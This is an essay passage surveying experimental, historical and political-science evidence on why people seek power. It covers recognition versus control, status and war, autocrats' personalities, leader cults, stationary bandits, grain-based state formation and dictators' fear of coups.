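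Two people in five will pay for power even when nobody can recognise them for having it. Some of those who seek high office may therefore want the power itself and regard recognition as a bonus. This finding supports a rival to Kojève's account more than it supports his own. Santori read Adam Smith's slaveholders in much this way, as men who enjoyed having things done by order.

The people who paid to choose also had somewhat more favourable views of army rule and of strong leaders who don't bother with parliament, and a less favourable view of democracy. They scored higher on a questionnaire about social dominance, which measures how much a person likes hierarchy between groups, and they cared less about equality when they divided money between strangers. All of these associations were small. The same people also scored higher on a questionnaire about the power motive. This is the experiment's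 closest link between power and status, because some of the questions are about prestige. But others are about influence, so the overall score can't show which of the two the participants wanted.

### What people do with power they have bought

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let people choose how much power to buy over a partner's earnings. She gave each of her 193 participants, who were undergraduates at the University of Arizona, $12.30 and a partner with the same amount. A participant could spend up to $2 on power, and the more she spent, the further she could raise or lower her partner's earnings. In one round, for example, each dollar let her change them by up to $2, so a participant who spent $1 kept $11.30 and could set her partner's earnings anywhere between $10.30 and $14.30.

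Gidseg sorted the participants by what they did over 11 such rounds.

| Type | Behaviour | Share of participants | Average change to partner's earnings when they bought power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Bought power and never lowered the partner's earnings | 28% | +$1.94 |
| Capricious | Raised them at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% | +$0.53 |
| Malevolent | Bought power and never raised them | 10% | −$1.67 |
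| Selfish | Bought power once or never | 24% | +$2.65 |

Malevolent participants were the smallest group, so someone who likes having power over others may use it kindly, as Kojève's improving tyrant was supposed to do. But the largest group sometimes helped their partners and sometimes harmed them. Gidseg found no reason for this in the partners' earnings, since every round started from the same $12.30.

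Participants seem to have bought much of their power just to have it. On average, they left 24% of it unused. Gidseg later let them choose between the outcome they had bought and one in which both people kept $12.30. The three types of people who regularly bought power turned down their own earlier outcome between 74% and 99% of the time. Many also paid real money to control their partner's "points", which were worth nothing to anyone. But malevolent participants who had already played for money bought much less power over points, presumably because they had wanted to make somebody poorer.

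Gidseg concludes that many people value power intrinsically. Boredom could also explain the result with the worthless points, since students who have come to take part in an experiment may prefer doing something to sitting through 11 rounds of doing nothing. She made participants pass a quiz on the rules and found that they wasted no less power in later rounds, so confusion is unlikely, but boredom remains possible. She could have ruled it out by selling participants control over points that belonged to no one. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, the link with authoritarian attitudes suggests that people weren't paying only to keep busy, though a small correlation can't prove it.

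The findings of Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, are harder to reconcile with these results. They ran experiments in France and Japan to test three possible reasons people value control: independence from others, power over others, and self-reliance, meaning the desire to depend on one's own efforts. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect.

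The experiments may not contradict each other, since a motive can be real but too weak to detect alongside a stronger one. But if so, people who insist on keeping control of a decision don't necessarily enjoy the power. They may just trust their own judgment, like a father who won't let his son drive the car because he trusts his own driving.

### Wanting to be free of others

Perhaps most people who seek a powerful job want to be free from other people's orders. Psychologists tested this in nine studies, some experimental and some correlational, in Europe, the United States and India. They compared two feelings that a powerful position may give people, influence over others and autonomy (freedom from the influence of others). Of the two, only the feeling of autonomy predicted how much people desired power. Their desire for power faded when they gained autonomy but not when they gained influence.

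This differs from what Gomez-Martinez and Herz found, but they asked another question. In their experiment, power couldn't bring anyone autonomy, and a large minority still paid for it. In the nine studies, both influence over others and autonomy were on offer, and people wanted autonomy much more. Many people probably have a mild desire for influence over others and a much stronger dislike of being under someone else's influence.

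*Power and Choice* proposes that power over others and choice in one's own life both serve a wish for personal control, so people who lack one want more of the other. An employee who can't choose her own hours may apply to become a manager, then lose interest in the job if the firm lets her choose them. If this is right, most ambition has a natural limit. More freedom would also be easier to provide than any of Fukuyama's outlets for ambition, since a society can give it to everybody but can't put everybody first. It might not satisfy a very suspicious person, who could feel safe from other people's orders only if he gave all the orders himself.

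Power also doesn't reliably bring the freedom that people seek from it. *Does influence beget autonomy?* (Leach, Weick and Lammers, 2017) combined new data from 298 people with earlier data from 498. People who had little control over their own lives also tended to have little influence over others, but people with a lot of influence didn't have unusually high control over their own lives. A ruler like Xenophon's Hiero, who has power but is stuck among his bodyguards, might conclude that he needs less power or that he needs more.

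### Does it matter who knows?

If people seek power for the sake of recognition, they should want it more when others will know they have it. Gidseg tested this too. Some participants knew that their partner, who would take part in a later session, would see the instructions and the choice they had made. Others knew that the partner would learn only that somebody had influenced his earnings. The two groups bought about the same amount of power and treated their partners similarly.

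Of these experiments, this one tests the third claim most directly, and its results did not support the claim. But the test was weak, because each group had only about 60 people and Gidseg compared the groups within each of her four types. The estimates are therefore very uncertain. For instance, capricious participants bought 29 cents' worth more power when the partner would know less, but with the usual margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from 28 cents less to 87 cents more. The study is also still a working paper, and one set of its figures is identical in two tables that measure different things, probably because of a copying error.

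More importantly, the participants could gain very little recognition. The partner never learned who had held power over him, and the participant never saw the partner's reaction. By contrast, Hegel's combatants fight face to face, and Kojève's statesman wants people to acknowledge him in particular.

People can even dislike being known as the one in charge. Gidseg describes a 2006 experiment by Dana and colleagues in which one person could either divide $10 with another or leave with $9, in which case the other person would get nothing and never hear about the money. People took the $9 much more often when the other person would otherwise have learned about the game. Some of them therefore gave up a dollar to keep the other person from knowing they could have shared. A politician with something to hide may likewise prefer to run the government from an obscure office.

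### Power without respect, and power under threat

A lack of recognition might affect how people use power even if it doesn't make them seek it. In *The destructive nature of power without status*, Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) gave people roles that varied in power and status, then let them pick activities for a partner to perform. People with power but low status picked more demeaning activities, such as making the partner bark like a dog, than people with any other combination of power and status. According to the Kellogg School (2011), where one of the researchers worked, the reasoning behind the experiment was that low status feels threatening and unpleasant, and power frees people to act on what they feel.

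Many people have seen something similar in a clerk whom nobody respects and who makes them fill in an extra form. Hobbes's seekers of glory behave in a similar way. But the experimenters assigned the power themselves, so the result can't show that people who feel disrespected seek power. It also comes from a brief encounter between strangers, in which making someone bark may have felt partly like a joke. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, it supports the idea that giving people control over others and then looking down on them is dangerous, which is a narrower idea than Kojève's.

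*The essential tension between leadership and power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) reports five experiments on people who were already in charge. In most conditions, the leaders did what was good for the group. But when their position was insecure, those with a strong motive to dominate put their own power first. They kept useful information from the group, excluded a highly skilled member and stopped another capable member from influencing the task. Leaders who cared little about dominance didn't do this.

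These results bear on how people keep power, which most of the other experiments don't cover. They give some support to a modest form of the fifth claim in the chain, that certain people will damage their own group to keep their position. But the leaders didn't plan to rule forever, and they were protecting their power, not necessarily the group's esteem for them. Someone who wanted the group to admire him might have kept the skilled member and taken some of the credit for her work.

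When Maner and Mead had the group compete against a rival group, the leaders stopped acting this way. History gives little support to the idea that foreign enemies restrain rulers for the same reason. Stalin had many of the Red Army's senior officers shot or imprisoned from 1937, while Germany was rearming. Excluding a skilled colleague can make a laboratory leader lose a game, but keeping one doesn't put his life at risk, as it can for a ruler.

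### From fourteen pence to a presidency

In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, where 1,200 points were worth £1, people willing to buy power gave up about 14 pence on average (163.5 points), and those who wanted to avoid it gave up about 8 pence. Gidseg's participants could spend no more than $2 a round. Such small amounts can show that a motive exists, but they are weak evidence of how much anyone would sacrifice for power over a country. People who would pay 14 pence for a moment's power include some who wouldn't give up an evening a week for it and others who might give up their marriages.

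The power in these experiments was also unusually harmless. In Gidseg's experiment, the participants' partners had no choice to lose, because their earnings were fixed if the participant bought nothing. In Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment, the participant took the decision from another bystander, and the strangers it affected never had a say. No participant in either experiment had to take a decision away from the people it affected, or punish them for resisting. A ruler who dominates people has to do these things, and many people who enjoy dividing money between strangers might hate doing them.

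The participants were mostly ordinary people, and many were students. Gomez-Martinez and Herz had a much more representative sample than Gidseg, with adults up to the age of 55 in six countries, balanced by age and sex. But even a perfect sample of the public would contain hardly any future rulers. If one person in ten thousand has the kind of ambition that Lincoln feared, an experiment with 1,514 participants would probably include no such person (1,514 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 0.15). So the fact that most people want only modest power is weak evidence against the fourth claim, that the wish has no limit short of ruling everyone. No experiment has tested that claim, because researchers can't offer participants power over everyone.

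A weak connection between wanting status and wanting power could still matter at the extremes. If we assume for illustration that both desires follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people have a desire for power more than two standard deviations above average. Among people whose desire for status is three standard deviations above average, that share would be about 4.4%, nearly twice as high, even if the two desires correlated at only 0.1. It would be about 28% if the correlation were 0.5.

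An experiment could fairly easily measure the correlation between wanting status and wanting power. Each participant would get some money to bid for two prizes. One would be an announcement, in front of people she knows, that she had done best at a task. The other would be the right to decide in secret what everyone else earned. If the people who bid most for the announcement also bid most for the secret right, wanting status and wanting power would go together even where power brings no status. If they bid for power only when the others would know who held it, there would be much better evidence for Kojève's view than there is now.

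## Have rulers and states fought for recognition?

Historians have to infer what a ruler such as Louis XIV wanted from what he said and did, because they can't test his motives in an experiment. This is difficult because several motives would often have led him to do the same thing. Political scientists have tried to learn more by counting the motives behind many wars, or by measuring how much a state or its leader cared about status before a conflict began.

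### What rulers say and what they give up

On 24 July 1914, Sergey Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, warned his colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia it "would henceforth have to take second place among the Powers". Within a week Russia had ordered a general mobilisation. Sazonov sounds as if he wanted recognition for his country. But in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a debate about status and war, Jack Levy points out that Sazonov said little about honour or status in his report to the tsar the next day. He wrote that Russia only wanted to keep Austria from dominating the Balkans, because the balance of power in Europe was in danger.

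Sazonov may have fitted his words to his audience. Words like "prestige" are also ambiguous. A shopkeeper who chases a boy over a stolen apple may feel insulted, or he may expect more thefts if he lets the boy go. In the second case he wants a reputation for resolve (other people's belief that he will fight) because it would prevent thefts. Jonathan Renshon, whose book the debate is about, and Levy interpret the same speech differently. Levy thinks Russia's leaders were worried about their reputation for resolve and the balance of power, while Renshon thinks they were mostly worried about status.

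Leaders' actions are better evidence, especially when leaders give up something else they want. In *The Past and Future of War*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2010) describes German commanders who argued at the end of the First World War for a last battle to uphold the country's honour, though they didn't expect to win. In October 1918 the navy's leaders ordered the fleet out against the British, and the sailors mutinied. It is hard to see what safety or territory Germany could have gained from the battle. But the motives were mixed, since a staff paper for the naval command argued that an honourable last fight would help Germany to build another fleet one day.

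It can also be unclear from the record whose motive led to a war. Louis XIV wrote in his memoirs that he did not need some of his officers, but that they needed him. French nobles looked for honour in war, and by 1691 at least 3,000 of them served in his elite corps. Some of his wars may therefore reflect his officers' wish for recognition as much as his own.

### Lebow's count of motives

Lebow presents the most ambitious count of motives for war, in that article and in his book *Why Nations Fight* (2010). He thinks people want esteem for its own sake, a motive he takes from Plato's spirited part of the soul. He also thinks they feel better about themselves when their country does well. He found that 94 of the roughly 150 wars between states since 1648 killed at least 1,000 people and involved a great power or a state on its way to becoming one. He then decided who started each of these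 wars and why, mostly from historians' accounts. Some had several motives, so he counted 107 in all.

| Motive | What Lebow means by it | Times counted | Share of 107 motives | Share of 94 wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Raising the state's rank among others | 62 | 58% | 66% |
| Security | Protecting territory, independence or the regime | 19 | 18% | 20% |
| Revenge | Usually, regaining land lost in an earlier war | 11 | 10% | 12% |
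| Interest | Increasing wealth | 8 | 7% | 9% |
| Other | For example, domestic politics | 7 | 7% | 7% |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from Lebow's counts and add up to more than 100% because some wars had more than one motive. Standing was a common motive in every period. Lebow found it in 11 of 16 wars in the eighteenth century, 21 of 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of 31 in the twentieth.

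Lebow says he tried to bias his count against his own theory. When historians disagreed about a war, he often credited both motives, so the First World War counts equally for security and standing, although he thinks standing mattered more. But another scholar could have made many of his judgements differently. If a state conquered its weaker neighbours until nobody dared to threaten it, Lebow would probably see a bid for standing, while someone who thinks states are mainly afraid of one another would see a search for safety. He also puts Hitler's wars of aggression in Europe under "other" because he thinks they defy rational explanation, yet elsewhere he lists Nazi Germany among the powers whose leaders sought supremacy out of hubris. His counts of who started wars also vary, with rising powers starting 29 in one passage and 16 in another.

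The count also leaves out the motives of the states that were attacked, which mostly fought for their safety, as Lebow acknowledges. Nor can it show how often the desire for recognition leads to conflict, because states that cared just as much about their standing may have stayed at peace for decades.

### Do slighted states start more wars?

A better test would measure how dissatisfied states were with their status and then see which of them started conflicts. Renshon did this in *Status Deficits and War* (2016) and developed the work in his book *Fighting for Status* (2017). He estimated each state's status from records of which countries sent diplomats to which others, giving more weight to embassies from countries that themselves attracted many embassies. He used a state's military and economic strength to estimate the status it expected, assuming that strong states think they deserve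 a high rank. The difference between the two estimates is the state's status deficit.

For example, a country that ranks third in strength but eighth in diplomatic recognition has a deficit of five places. Renshon also used the diplomatic records to group states that seem to compare themselves with one another, because he thought most governments care more about their rank among their neighbours than their rank in the world.

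He found that states with larger deficits were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes, and that deficits within a state's own group mattered particularly. Starting a conflict and winning one both seemed to raise a state's status over the next five and ten years. The link between deficits and starting conflicts was statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect is big. Wars are also rare. Even if being slighted doubled a state's chance of starting one from 1% to 2% a year, the state would still start none in most decades.

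A more serious difficulty is that a state's deficit depends partly on its strength. If two states have the same number of embassies, the one with the bigger army has the bigger deficit by definition, and is also better able to attack, as Robert Trager points out in the roundtable by Levy and colleagues. Researchers can adjust for strength only as well as they can measure it, and measures of strength differ a great deal. Lebow and a colleague multiplied each country's economic output by its population and found that Russia was Europe's strongest power for most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. People at the time thought it was France until 1815, and later Britain. Russia therefore had a status deficit for almost two hundred years if we use Lebow's measure, but hardly any if we use the judgment of people at the time.

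Even if slighted states do fight more, they may want status for the influence it brings. Renshon argues that states start conflicts because it is a sensible way to gain status, rather than because their leaders are angry. Joslyn Barnhart notes the surprising result that starting a conflict raised a state's status almost as much as starting one and winning. She suggests that a state that picks a fight shows others how highly it ranks itself and how much it will sacrifice to be treated accordingly. In 1905 and 1911, Germany threatened war over Morocco, where it had little to gain materially. On her reading, it wanted Britain and France to treat it as a world power. This is about as close as a state gets to Hegel's figures, who fight for acknowledgment rather than material gain.

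Renshon assumes that leaders' concern for status mirrors that of their states. Kathleen Powers objects that people in his own experiments differed in how strongly they reacted to a threat to their status, and that his sources often mention a leader's personal preoccupation with prestige. Finding out whether individual rulers matter requires comparing different leaders of the same country.

### Presidents from the American South

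*Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compared American presidents raised in the South with those raised elsewhere. The white South has long had a culture of honour, in which a man who lets an insult pass loses the respect of others. In experiments by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, Southerners who had been insulted became more upset and behaved more aggressively than other Americans. If Southern presidents carry this upbringing into office, they should be less willing than other presidents to back down in a dispute with another country.

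An earlier version of the analysis, in Dafoe's *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (2012), covers 192 military disputes from 1816 to 2001, each between the United States and one other country. Eleven presidents count as Southern, and 64 of the disputes began under them. Those disputes lasted almost twice as long as the others, and the United States was nearly twice as likely to use force in them and nearly three times as likely to win. To test whether chance could explain these differences, Dafoe and Caughey repeatedly reassigned the label "Southern" to presidents at random. Only about 3% of the reassignments produced differences at least as favourable to their theory. The published article reports similar ratios.

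This is better evidence than Lebow's or Renshon's that a leader's own concerns affect war. Americans don't usually choose a president for the foreign crises he will face, and three of the Southerners took office only because a non-Southern president had died. But 11 presidents is a small sample, and growing up in the South may affect a politician in other ways. Dafoe and Caughey matched presidents on factors including the international situation when they took office, and found the same pattern.

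Their result is about a reputation for resolve, though, which a president might want for several reasons. Dafoe treats honour as an extra reason not to back down. He says leaders could value it for its own sake, but they could also believe that weakness invites attack, act out of habit, or fear that voters would punish a retreat. Another of his findings suggests that leaders want a reputation for what it gets them. He expected leaders to care more about their reputations early in office than later, because they had less of a record and longer to benefit from a good reputation. When he compared the same leaders at both stages, their behaviour in disputes fitted this prediction. A leader who wanted respect only for its own sake would have no obvious reason to care less about it after a few years.

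Southern presidents also got into disputes no more often than others, at about 1.6 a year, so they don't seem to have sought people to dominate. Honour may have made some Southerners cautious about entering a fight. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia was wary of sending troops to Vietnam because he believed that once the country had committed its flag there was "no turning back". After the war began, he and other Southern leaders in Congress became the firmest opponents of withdrawal.

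### Gaining standing without a war

States have often tried to raise their standing without attacking anybody. Lebow mentions national airlines and space exploration, on which governments have spent vast sums, often without expecting a profit. In April 1961, days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, John F. Kennedy asked his vice-president for a space programme with dramatic results "in which we could win". The Moon landing that followed brought the United States enormous admiration but gave it no power over other countries. The rivals' rockets had much in common with their missiles, but competing in space was much safer than fighting a war.

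New weapons can serve a similar purpose. In March 2018, Vladimir Putin announced a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Barry O'Neill argues in the roundtable that neither changes the strategic situation, because Russia could already destroy the United States after suffering a first strike. He argues that they probably appeal to Putin because of their prestige. Putin presented them as an answer to American missile defences, so he may also have been worried about future defences.

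Other governments have sought status in areas where they could do well. Norway can't compete with great powers in military strength, but it has sought standing through peace mediation and aid. The political scientists Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko argue in *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003) that Mikhail Gorbachev tried something similar for the Soviet Union, which was losing the arms race. He hoped it could be great by creating a more peaceful world order, and in December 1988 he told the United Nations he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. The Soviet economy also badly needed the savings, so Gorbachev might have made the cuts without caring about greatness. But being able to present them as leadership must have made them easier.

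A state may also stop seeking status when doing so becomes too expensive. Germany had built a battle fleet partly to make Britain treat it as an equal. In 1911 and 1912 it abandoned the naval race and moved money back to the army, and its relations with Britain improved for a while. Levy argues from this that Germany wasn't willing to fight Britain for status at that point, even if it wanted status as badly as Renshon thinks.

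Whether a state that wants recognition goes to war therefore depends heavily on what other states admire. In Louis XIV's Europe, a king could hardly win glory without conquest. Lebow thinks this has changed, and points to a 2006 survey in 23 countries, after the invasion of Iraq, in which people strongly preferred that Europe become more influential than the United States. Renshon's finding that conflict raises status is an average over a much longer period, so it may no longer hold. According to Lebow, rising powers have also usually avoided fighting the great powers whose acceptance they wanted. They were more willing to fight weaker neighbours, because they could prove themselves by winning.

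### Do autocrats want admiration more than other leaders do?

Wars are only indirect evidence of why people seek to rule, because a ruler who took power for some other reason may still start a war to impress foreigners. Psychologists have tried to measure rulers' motives more directly, but they usually can't survey rulers.

The American psychologist David Winter studied their speeches instead. In *Leader Appeal, Leader Performance, and the Motive Profiles of Leaders and Followers* (1987), he scored presidents' first inaugural addresses for images of power, achievement and friendship. Power images included controlling, persuading and impressing people. Presidents who used more of these images were more likely to take the country into a war, and historians tended to rate them as greater.

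The method lets researchers study dead presidents, but speechwriters draft many of these addresses, and a president who takes office in a dangerous year has more reason to talk about strength. More importantly, Winter's power score has the same weakness as Gomez-Martinez and Herz's questionnaire, because it combines the wish to control people with the wish to impress them. The link with greatness is also hard to interpret, because if historians admire presidents partly for the wars they won, a president who wants posterity's recognition has a reason to fight a war.

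In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen*, Nai and Toros (2020) asked experts to rate the personalities of 157 candidates in 81 elections between June 2016 and July 2019. About six scholars rated each candidate on average. Nai and Toros classed 14 candidates as having autocratic tendencies, including Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Viktor Orbán. These 14 scored lower than the other candidates on agreeableness and emotional stability. They scored higher on psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and narcissism, which includes a tendency to seek attention and admiration. These three differences remained when Nai and Toros compared the 14 only with other right-wing politicians.

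The higher narcissism ratings fit the idea that autocrats want recognition as superior more than other politicians do. But the experts had watched these men govern or campaign. A scholar who sees a president put up his portrait everywhere will probably rate him as narcissistic, so the ratings may partly reflect the autocratic behavior they are meant to help explain. Nai and Toros also chose the 14 themselves, from politicians whom observers often describe as autocrats, and those observers may have been reacting to a coarse manner as much as to a threat to the courts. Nai and Toros had good reasons for using expert ratings, since observers' ratings of ordinary people often agree with how those people rate themselves, but such ratings may be less accurate for rulers, who have unusually good reasons to put on an act.

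Holding power may also change people, so the ratings would need to come from before a leader took office. The study covers only election candidates, which leaves out the rulers of China and North Korea and everyone who never sought power. Autocrats also differ from one another. According to the University of Amsterdam (2020), Putin scored relatively high on strategic planning. The university also reports that only men fitted the strongman profile, and that Nai wasn't sure whether this was because women's personalities differ or because so few women hold such positions.

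### Are leader cults about vanity?

A leader cult can be evidence that a ruler wants recognition, but it isn't conclusive. Saparmurat Niyazov, the president of Turkmenistan until 2006, put up a golden statue of himself that turned to face the sun, and renamed January after himself. This suggests that he loved praise, but an insecure ruler with no vanity might have reasons to do the same.

In *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), the political scientist Lisa Wedeen studied the personality cult of Hafez al-Assad, who ruled Syria from 1970 to 2000. Official publicity called him, among other things, the country's premier pharmacist. Hardly anyone believed this, and Wedeen argues that the cult didn't depend on belief. Syrians had to act as if they revered Assad, and each time they did, they showed one another that the regime could make them say ridiculous things. They also became accomplices in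 what they privately mocked. When everyone praises the president in public, people can't tell which of their neighbours would join them in a protest.

Xavier Márquez, in *Two Models of Political Leader Cults* (2018), distinguishes cults that persuade people from cults that work as rituals, in which people take part partly because others are watching. He has also described how praise inflates, which can happen even if the leader hasn't asked for it. Once everybody calls the leader great, an official who wants to seem especially loyal has to call him a genius, and soon it is dangerous to call him merely great.

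Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel argue in *Cults of Personality, Preference Falsification, and the Dictator's Dilemma* (2020) that a dictator can't easily find out who supports him, because everyone has a reason to claim they do. But insincere praise is unpleasant, more so for some people than for others, so he learns something about who supports him by watching who praises him.

Suppose 10 of a ruler's 100 officials are disloyal. He asks all of them to give a speech extravagantly praising him, and 90% of the loyal officials do it but only half of the disloyal ones. Nine loyal officials and five disloyal ones refuse, so the chance that a refuser is disloyal is about 36% (5 ÷ 14), up from 10% before the speeches. Among the 86 who praised him, it is about 6%. But a cult can't fully silence disloyalty and also expose it. If the penalty for refusing is so harsh that everyone gives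 the speech, the ruler learns nothing about who is disloyal, though the cult can still protect him, as in Wedeen's account, by keeping his opponents from finding one another.

A vain ruler would sometimes act differently from one who wants control. The vain ruler would want sincere praise and enjoy hearing it in private, while the ruler who wants control needs the praise to be public and may not mind if it is absurd. The pharmacist example fits control better, although a ruler who was vain enough might believe even that claim.

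Some personality cults honour dead leaders, who can't enjoy them. After Lenin died in 1924, his successors embalmed him against his widow's wishes and put him on display, which strengthened their own claim to rule. A ruler can also dominate a country for decades without demanding monuments. Fidel Castro held power in Cuba for almost fifty years and asked before he died that nobody name streets after him or put up statues of him. He didn't avoid attention, though, as his face was on posters and his speeches lasted for hours.

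Praise from people a ruler doesn't control is better evidence of vanity. Elena Ceaușescu, the wife of Romania's dictator, had left school early but claimed to be a distinguished chemist. On a state visit to Britain in 1978, she collected honours from scientific institutions. She had no need to test the loyalty of British chemists. But Romanian newspapers could report the honours, which may have helped the regime look respected at home.

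A ruler who pursued applause at the expense of his own safety would be the most telling case, and the emperor Nero may have been one. In the 60s AD he sang in public, first in Italy and then on a long tour of Greek festivals, which many upper-class Romans found disgraceful in an emperor. The performances gave him some control over his audience, since Tacitus says that spies in the theatre noted who looked bored. But Suetonius reports that Nero was terrified of the judges. He also reports that when Nero's deputy wrote that affairs in Rome required him, Nero answered that the man should hope for him to return worthy of Nero. By the following summer he had lost the support of the army and the Senate and killed himself. Tacitus and Suetonius both wrote decades later, for readers who despised Nero, and they may have embellished the story. If it is even roughly true, he risked his throne for applause.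 But he was already emperor when he began to perform, so the story doesn't show that he had wanted to rule for the same reason.

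## What else explains why power becomes concentrated?

Nero became emperor at 16 because his mother had persuaded his predecessor, Claudius, to adopt him, though he may later have risked his throne for applause. Other rulers have wanted money, feared what would happen to them out of office, or hoped to advance a cause. Wars and large organisations can also put power in the hands of a few people, whatever those people want.

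### Bandits who settle down

Many rulers may simply live off the people they rule. Olson (1993) starts *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most of the subjects of one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to bandits like White Wolf, who robbed a place and left.

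Olson, an American economist, explains that a roving bandit takes whatever he can, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can instead collect a tax every year. He gets more if he leaves his victims enough to make work worthwhile, and he has a reason to build roads. If he collects a third of any rise in his subjects' income, he gains from spending another dollar on roads as long as it raises that income by more than three dollars. Olson calls him a stationary bandit and thinks most governments of large populations began this way.

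How well the bandit behaves depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose he collects $10 a year in tax from a farm that he could seize and sell for $50. Ignoring interest, he makes more by taxing the farm than by seizing it only if he rules for more than five years.

Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested the theory in the eastern Congo, where the government had lost large areas to armed groups. His surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites for each year since 1995, relying mostly on residents' memories. He then looked at what armed groups did when the world price of a local mineral changed. The price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000 because Sony had announced a new games console, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked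 for somewhere safe to put their money.

Coltan is easy to tax because porters carry it out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds at most about ten grams a day and can hide it by swallowing it. So we should expect a stationary bandit to tax coltan at the mine and find some other way to profit from gold.

The armed groups did roughly that. When coltan became valuable, they fought over the mines, then settled there, taxed the bags of coltan leaving the mines and protected the miners. They did this mainly near airstrips, from which traders could export the coltan. When gold became valuable, they settled in the villages where the miners' families spent the money. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed sales at the local market and charged a poll tax. These effects were moderate. Doubling the American price of coltan raised an index of taxation and protection at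 the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, and doubling the price of gold raised a similar index in the villages by 0.33.

It is hard to see why militia leaders would have wanted more recognition when the price of coltan rose in 2000, or why those near airstrips would have wanted it most. Money explains much better where they chose to rule. It doesn't explain as well why they led militias at all, since armed groups were already fighting in the region before the price rose. They probably also wanted more than money. Households did better when a militia or members of the Congolese army controlled their village, but not when a group from outside did. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes this difference to how much each kind of group cared about the villagers.

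*On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, tests Olson's claim about time. After an international military operation stopped armed groups from taxing certain villages, they violently plundered those villages.

Olson says less about what rulers want the money for. He mentions Versailles and Imelda Marcos's three thousand pairs of shoes, but he thinks autocrats harm their subjects most through their appetites for military power, international prestige and larger domains. Olson's theory and Kojève's are equally consistent with a king taxing his peasants as heavily as he can to build a palace that will impress other kings.

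In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats such rulers as something like profit-maximisers, which doesn't seem to describe Stalin or Mao. Mao's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, starved tens of millions of people, many of them peasants whose grain supported his government. A bandit who cared only about revenue would have listened when his defence minister criticised the policy in 1959, but Mao dismissed the minister and continued the policy.

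### Crops that a ruler can seize

The wish to live off other people might also explain why early states arose only in some regions. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this depended on whether people grew food that others could take. Farmers harvest wheat all at once and have to store it for the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. They can leave cassava in the ground until they need it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. A village that lives on cassava may therefore have plenty to eat but nothing a distant king could use.

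This contradicts an older theory, held by Adam Smith and others, that productive farming created a surplus, which made rulers possible. Mayshar and colleagues think rulers came first and created the surplus by taking food that farmers would otherwise have used to raise more children.

They tested both theories on more than 1,200 pre-industrial societies, using a five-level scale that runs from villages with no authority above them to large states. A ruler might have forced his subjects to grow grain, which would make grain a result of the state. To account for this, they estimated from the local climate how many more calories grain would yield than root crops, and used that to predict which societies grew grain. Growing grain raised a society by roughly one level, for instance from independent villages to a small chiefdom. The productivity of the land made no clear difference. They found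 a similar pattern in the locations of ancient cities, and after Columbus, when crops from the Americas changed what farmers elsewhere could grow.

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) replicated the study in *The Origin of the State*, named after the original, and got nearly the same results from the same data and methods. But the support weakened when they made other reasonable choices. After they limited the influence of places where grain had the largest advantage, the effect of grain was about half as big and no longer statistically significant. Among societies that farmed, those that relied more on farming of any kind had more hierarchy. They rechecked only the results for the 1,200 societies, so the evidence from ancient cities and from the period after Columbus stands for now.

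In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*, Opie and Atkinson placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages and estimated how farming, taxes and states had developed along its branches. They write in *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago* that grain farming predicted later states, whereas irrigation and fertiliser were as likely to result from states as to cause them.

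Whether people could leave also affected where power became concentrated. *The Origins of States*, a newsletter article, describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who compared the productivity of each patch of land with that of its surroundings. They found that states were more likely to form where fertile land had poor land around it, as in the Nile valley. Farmers there could not escape a would-be king without moving into the desert, while farmers in the American Midwest could find equally good soil elsewhere.

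None of this shows what the first rulers wanted. Mayshar and colleagues write that their theory requires "neither benign nor self-serving motivations". A chief who wanted either admiration or food would have gained more power among wheat farmers than among cassava farmers.

### Fear of letting go

A ruler who cares little for money or praise may still take more power because he is afraid of losing what he has. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Members of their own regimes removed 205 of them (68%) in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign powers 16. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally or stepped down under their regime's rules, so it doesn't mean that 68% of all dictators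 fall to a coup. But a dictator has good reason to fear his generals more than a popular uprising. He may then dismiss the ablest of them and put his relatives in charge of the police, which concentrates power further.

In data collected by Hein Goemans and his colleagues, roughly two in five dictators went into exile, went to prison or died violently soon after losing office, compared with fewer than one in ten democratic leaders. Some of this difference may reflect what the dictators had done. Each crime that helps a ruler stay in power also makes it more dangerous for him to leave. Promises of safety may not help him much. Charles Taylor gave up the presidency of Liberia in 2003 in return for refuge in Nigeria, but Nigeria handed him over three years later and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

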